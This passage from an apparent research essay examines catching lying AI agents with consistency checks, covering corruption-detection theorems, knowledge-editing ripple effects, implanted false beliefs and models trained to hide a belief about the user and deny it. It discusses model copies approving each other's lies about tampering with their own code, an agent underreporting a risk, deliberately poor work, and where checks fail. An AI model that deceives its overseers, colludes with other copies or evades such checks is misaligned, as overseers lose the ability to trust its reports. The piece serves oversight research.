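A star, in which one central node is joined to all the others, has a critical number of two. Suppose a coordinating agent checks 1,000 worker agents, and the workers check only the coordinator. If the coordinator and one worker are corrupt, they can make it impossible to certify any of the other 999. Having the workers also check each other would remove this weakness.

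Jin and colleagues also show how to find a truthful node quickly when the number of corrupt nodes is at most half the critical number. The checker removes a pair of neighbours if either denounces the other, and repeats this until no denunciations remain. Each removed pair contains at least one corrupt node, because two truthful neighbours would approve each other. The largest connected group left is truthful. By contrast, choosing nearly the smallest possible set of nodes to corrupt is NP-hard in general if a well-known conjecture about expansion is true. This difficulty offers little protection when the graph has an obvious weak point, such as the centre of a star.

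### When honest nodes make mistakes

These theorems assume that truthful nodes never make mistakes about their neighbours. *Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) lets each of their reports be wrong independently with a fixed probability. If the truthful majority is a fixed share above one half and the graph expands well enough, the checker can classify almost every node using a number of reports proportional to n. If truthful and corrupt nodes are nearly equal in number, it needs on the order of n log n reports, because it must ask about each pair of neighbours repeatedly and take the majority answer.

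Taking a majority vote works only if the errors are independent. If a truthful node is wrong at random 10% of the time, the majority of five reports is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a language model that misunderstands a neighbour's work will probably misunderstand it again on the next four attempts, so the error rate stays near 10%.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) studies networks of language-model agents that exchange answers to the same question. It distinguishes reliable, faulty and adversarial agents, which describes AI systems better than a division into perfect examiners and liars.

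### Many systems or one

The theorems fit a company that runs many agents and has each one check several others. They show how the company can judge nearly the whole network by combining scattered checks, and why it should spread those checks out like the edges of an expander. But they assume that a truthful examiner can recognise a corrupt neighbour. If an agent's false report is too complex for the others to recognise as false, no arrangement of checks will expose it.

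A truthful majority is also hard to guarantee when all the agents are copies of one model. If that model is disposed to lie about tampering with its own code, all 1,000 copies may tell the same lie and approve each other. The checker would then get the same results as if every copy were honest. Using models from different developers makes a truthful majority more plausible, though those models may still share mistakes.

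Comparing answers directly doesn't solve this problem. *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) describes an alternative to the PMC model in which a node gives two of its neighbours the same input and compares their responses. But two copies of one model can give the same false answer, as ARC's human simulators can.

The theorems fit even less well when one model answers every question and reports which answers conflict. If we treat its true answers as truthful nodes and its false ones as corrupt nodes, the theorems require the model to report every conflict between a true answer and a false one. A liar has no reason to do that, however many of its other answers are true.

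Even where the assumptions hold, the checker may be unable to classify the node that matters. A corrupt party could surround that node with corrupt neighbours, as in the argument about finding every faulty unit. In a graph of degree 240, this would take 240 other corrupt nodes, and truthful nodes elsewhere would probably expose many of them. The checker would then know that the surrounded node's answer was unverified and could examine it by hand.

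## How dense are real relations, and do models' lies follow them?

The random graph of degree 10 was an assumption. The number of covering lies a real lie needs depends on how many other facts follow from the fact being lied about. Research on knowledge editing provides some counts of these dependent facts. An editing method changes one fact in a trained language model, such as which club a footballer plays for, without retraining the whole model. If the new fact is false, the edited model is in much the same position as a liar, because other answers have to change to match.

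*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit's severity as the number of facts it affects. An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes which country the Colosseum is in and which language people speak in Rome. Giving the musician Prince another sibling affects little beyond his family. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tests their consequences up to two steps away. Apart from the first row, the figures below are averages.

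| | Recent facts | Random facts | Facts about popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wikidata facts about the subject | 31.7 | 13.3 | 115.2 |
| Test questions per edit | 26.8 | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Tests of facts that should stay the same | 5.7 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| Tests of the same fact under another name | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Tests of other consequences | 19.3 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

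A popular subject has nearly nine times as many recorded facts as a random one, yet its edits have about the same number of tested consequences. Many of the extra facts have nothing to do with the edit. For example, giving Prince a new sibling doesn't change who his mother was. RippleEdits covers only 54 kinds of relation, so the real number of consequences is higher. The missing relations may add more consequences for popular subjects, whose edits Cohen and colleagues expected to be more severe. Still, a long database entry doesn't guarantee that any one fact in it has many relations.

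Most of these consequences are also easy for a liar to cover. Between 10 and 17 per edit are chained questions, such as the profession of Prince's sibling, whose answers follow from the edited fact and one other. A chained question usually has no relations beyond those two facts, so a liar who changes its answer creates no new contradiction. Only about three tests per edit use rules that connect separate facts, such as the rule that if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling.

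We can't estimate expansion from these counts, because two steps are too few. In the wrapped grid, 12 questions lie within two steps of any given question. In a large random graph of degree 4, about 16 do, although the random graph expands far better. Within five steps, the totals are 60 for the grid and about 480 for the random graph. Estimating expansion would require following consequences much further, and Cohen and colleagues leave longer chains and the graph structure of edits to later work. Even fast growth wouldn't prove good expansion, since a branching tree grows just as fast but splits into two large pieces when one relation near its root is missing.

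### Edits that leave their neighbours behind

In 2023, edited models often failed to carry a change through to related facts. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, but methods that alter a model's weights still averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, one such method, ROME, followed the logical rules 54% of the time for random facts but only 5.5% of the time for popular subjects.

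Telling the model to imagine that the new fact was true worked better. With this method, GPT-3 scored between 78% and 90% on average, though only 31% on the logical rules for popular subjects. In a sample of 100 questions about such rules, it declined to answer 49. A checker would find no contradiction in these refusals, or in any others.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J using the same benchmark. On average, 62.5% of the related facts changed as they should have, but the edits also spoiled 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Edits did more of this damage where the facts to be preserved were packed more densely, but they did not spread the intended change any better there. Huang and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations.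 Their method improves both spreading and preservation by at least 7%.

A falsehood inserted into a model this way should be easy to expose. If ten neighbouring answers each changed independently with probability 62.5%, all ten would change in only about 1% of edits. The spoiled facts would add further contradictions, but because they are unrelated to the falsehood, they would also mislead a checker about where it was.

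### Falsehoods that spread

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) got falsehoods to spread much further. They put 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one at a time, using three methods. The first was a prompt, chosen from 20 candidates, that asserted the fact as convincingly as possible. The second, AlphaEdit, alters selected weights. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model further on 40,000 invented news articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

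For each fact, Slocum and colleagues started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. They did this partly because a false fact leaves the answers to related questions undecided. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, either the year would have a different length or something else would have to keep it the same. The description settles such questions in advance, so the researchers in effect wrote the covering lies themselves and then trained the model on them.

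Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of task to test how far each falsehood reached. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a practical task was to write code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications covered temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the claim. For a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few assumed quantities, the model had to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. This required reasoning about how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the falsehood or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

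Both the prompts and the documents changed answers on all three tests, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. A model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. When another model spent four turns of a debate pointing out contradictions, the prompted models often abandoned the false claim, while the models trained on documents usually defended it with details from the invented world. In a separate test of six facts with Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning did not consistently weaken the false belief.

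Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. When all the documents were paraphrases of the original description, models did about as well on direct questions as those trained on more varied documents, but much worse on the indirect tests. So a falsehood seems to spread partly because it appears in many settings in the training documents, and not only because the model infers what follows from it.

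Implausible falsehoods were more fragile. The 24 facts ranged from invented events after the model's training data ended, through subtle errors such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, to absurdities such as a false law of gravity. The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The question-relation graph could explain this, since the true law constrains far more of the model's other answers than a baking temperature does. But the true law also appears more often in the training data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Slocum and colleagues did find that the probability the original model gave a falsehood accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

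Other experiments found less spreading. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a forum post, used three of the implausible facts on smaller versions of Llama 3 and estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activity. After the version with eight billion parameters was trained on false baking instructions, its estimated probability for the falsehood rose by 38 percentage points, but its probabilities for 20 related statements fell by 2 points on average. In the version with three billion parameters, the probabilities for the related statements rose by 27 points, though those for unrelated statements changed as well. The falsehood made the related statements more likely but didn't imply them, so a model could believe it without changing its view of them and still be consistent. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on documents about factory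 farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the attitudes they expressed in direct answers, but not what they did in practical tasks or how they answered loosely related questions.

### Why an implanted belief isn't a lie

Under the MASK benchmark's definition of a lie, a model that repeats a wrong baking temperature it has come to believe is making an honest error. Slocum and colleagues looked for hidden disbelief with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Ordinary truth probes mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most absurd claims. They then trained stricter probes on a smaller model that held 20 implanted falsehoods and 20 implanted truths. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed three of the five invented events set before the training data ended and all of those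 set after.

A consistency check can't tell such errors from lies. That doesn't matter if the checker only wants to find false answers, but it does if the checker must decide whether to correct a mistake or stop trusting the system. These experiments measure how far a sincere falsehood spreads. A liar still knows the truth, though, and may keep using it where nobody has asked about the lie.

### A secret that shows in French

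Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built models that do this. They first surveyed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Some might only have learned a fixed reply. So Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models of their own, from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

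Some of these models believe that the user is a woman and have learned to conceal it. When the user asks whether the model thinks they are male or female, the model reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. It then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. But when asked to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery and being pleased with the trip, the model writes "allée" and "contente", the forms a woman would use about herself.

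So the model's lie about what it knows conflicts with its behaviour on a related question. Cooney and colleagues also tried new situations where gender was relevant but nobody asked about it directly. Models built on Qwen 3.5 relied on the secret belief in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. Even a fully coherent model wouldn't reach 100%, because some of the questions have good answers that don't depend on gender.

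Many translations could be stronger evidence than one, since a model without any such belief still has to choose some form each time. Suppose a checker sends ten different sentences in ten new conversations, and a model without the secret uses feminine forms 20% of the time. If its choices are independent, it will use them in at least seven of the ten conversations in about 0.1% of tests. A model that uses them 78% of the time will reach seven in about 84% of tests. The test would be much weaker for a model that secretly believes the user is a man, because French uses the masculine by default.

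Cooney and colleagues' own detectors work differently, and the paper reports their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 0.50. The figures below are medians over all the trained models, including those that hide other things, such as deliberately poor work on mathematics questions.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy |
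|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | Another model reads the reasoning and the answer | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity as the model answers whether it has just lied | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the answer itself | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 follow-up questions | 0.50 |

The last three detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that had only been prompted to lie. The judge scored high on the trained models partly because the researchers had discarded conversations in which the reasoning didn't reveal the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

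None of the four detectors compares answers across a graph of relations. The judge comes closest because it can detect disagreement between the reasoning and the answer, but it is given only one conversation and would miss a translation in another. The last detector deliberately uses questions unrelated to the lie and checks for a pattern in the probabilities.

Comparing the denial with translations might catch a model whose reasoning nobody can read, but a checker that doesn't already suspect the model of hiding a belief about the user's gender has no reason to try French. The models had also not learned to avoid contradicting their denials. A model that always gave both the masculine and the feminine form would avoid the contradiction, but it would no longer be using its belief about the user. The secret would then be fairly harmless, unlike the hidden goals that worried the reader of Yudkowsky's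 essay.

### Having a model write the related questions

If people can't think of enough relations, a model may be able to supply them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* does this for predictions, using ten rules of probability. Some of these rules cover the "and" and "or" questions described earlier. Under three of the others, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, two wordings of one question must get the same probability, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies.

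The size of a violation is the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The checker counts only violations at least as large as that of a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. Even so, o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, broke the negation rule in 52% to 58% of cases, depending on the set of questions, and the rule about wording in 53% to 56%. It broke the rule about implications in only 18% to 27%, but one would expect a lower rate there because an implication excludes fewer combinations of answers than a two-way relation does. Later models may break all these rules less often.

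Measuring violations by betting profit helps catch small lies about rare events. The earlier agent believed an experiment had an 8% risk of damage but reported 4%. If it also reports a 92% chance of no damage, the violation is about 0.007, while the same gap of four percentage points around 50% would give only 0.0016. The lie would still pass at the tolerance of 0.01, but a checker with a lower tolerance could catch it without flagging every small disagreement about more likely events.

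Many generated questions do little to make a lie spread. A negation or rewording is usually related only to the original question, so a liar can answer it falsely too without contradicting any other answer. A hundred rewordings would require a hundred more false answers but add no connection to the rest of the graph. Questions formed with "and" or "or" do connect separate questions.

Passing the checks doesn't make a forecaster accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of them. When *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but their accuracy and their consistency on other rules didn't reliably improve.

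### Finding relations among answers that already exist

A checker often has a large collection of statements and needs to know which ones bear on each other. An inference model is a language model trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) uses one to turn several answers to the same question into a graph. If one answer gives the date of an event as 1926 and another as the 1920s, the graph records that the first implies the second instead of treating them as disagreeing. The paper uses the graph to estimate how uncertain the answering model is, and reports its largest improvements over an older method on questions whose answers have this kind of structure.

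Dong and colleagues also tested whether the inference model's verdicts were consistent with each other. If one answer implies a second and the second implies a third, the first must imply the third, and this held 97.0% of the time. If one answer contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first, and this held 92.8% of the time. Some verdicts must therefore be wrong, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. But the rates don't measure accuracy, because a model that made the same mistake in both directions would score perfectly on the second test.

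*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) reports another kind of mistake. The researchers asked two early versions of ChatGPT to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, a hundred times for each pair. The weaker version sometimes gave a 0 to the claims that evolution has been conclusively demonstrated and that the earth is flat, explaining that science supports the first and refutes the second. But the two claims don't contradict each other, so the model had checked them against its own knowledge instead of comparing them. A checker that made this mistake would record a relation between any true claim and any false one. Its results would then depend on the inference model already knowing the truth, and the graph would add nothing. The stronger version, GPT-4, showed no sign of this mistake.

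Comparing claims in pairs also misses some contradictions. Huntsman and colleagues give an example with three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. They propose to find such cases with sheaves, which are mathematical structures that attach information to overlapping regions and specify how the information on a large region determines that on a smaller one. Pieces that agree wherever they overlap fit together into a single whole, and when they don't agree, the theory can describe what prevents it. The standard illustration is the Penrose triangle, a drawing of an impossible object whose corners could each exist but can't be joined as the drawing shows.

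For lies, the regions would be small groups of claims that a language model had rated for consistency, and the sheaf would combine the ratings. Huntsman and colleagues outlined this second stage but did not build it. They also point out that connecting too many claims makes the calculation infeasible, while connecting too few makes it reveal very little. Existing methods can measure how far the regions are from agreeing, which would let a checker tolerate small errors. But like the coherence methods discussed earlier, a sheaf would still accept a false story whose parts all fit together.

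### What these errors do to the search for one lie

We can see how much a machine's mistakes matter in the earlier random graph, which has 1,000 questions, 5,000 two-way relations and one false answer. The checker has the list of relations and uses an inference model to judge whether each one is broken. We assume each verdict is wrong independently with a fixed probability. Honest contradictions have the same effect as wrong verdicts, so the rate should include both.

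Counting all the reported contradictions doesn't reveal the lie. At an error rate of 7%, the checker raises about 350 false alarms, and this number typically varies by about 18 between sets of honest answers. The lie adds only about nine reported contradictions. The test for individual questions described earlier, which flags a question if more than half of its ten relations appear broken, does much better.

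| Error rate per relation | False alarms among 5,000 relations | Honest questions flagged, out of 1,000 | Chance of flagging the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 150 | almost none | over 99.9% |
| 7% | 350 | 0.02 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 6 | 97% |
| 30% | 1,500 | 47 | 85% |

Errors about as frequent as the inference model's disagreements with itself would therefore do little harm, provided that the checker compares the answers across every relation. At an error rate of 50%, which is close to how often o1-mini broke the negation rule, the method fails completely, because a false answer repairs as many relations as it breaks and the checker can't tell it from a true one.

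This calculation assumes the checker already has the list of relations. If it has to find them, it must search 499,500 pairs of questions, of which only 1% have a relation. Suppose the inference model finds all the real relations but also reports a false one for 1% of the unrelated pairs. The checker then has about as many false relations as real ones, and true answers will break roughly half of the false ones. The same test still flags the lie almost every time, along with fewer than one honestly answered question on average. If the model reports false relations for 5% of unrelated pairs, the test flags about 70 honestly answered questions and misses the lie about 9% of the time. Examining 70 answers by hand is still much less work than examining 1,000.

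Missing relations make a lie easier to hide. If the inference model finds only three of a question's ten relations, the lie is checked against only three answers, and two wrong verdicts are enough to hide it. RippleEdits found about three rule-based consequences per edit, so some real questions may have only about three relations to begin with.

Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic. An inference model that misreads one answer, perhaps because of an ambiguous date, will probably misjudge most of that answer's relations. To avoid mistaking an honest answer for a lie, the checker would need to reword the answer, use a different kind of model or ask the speaker what the date meant.
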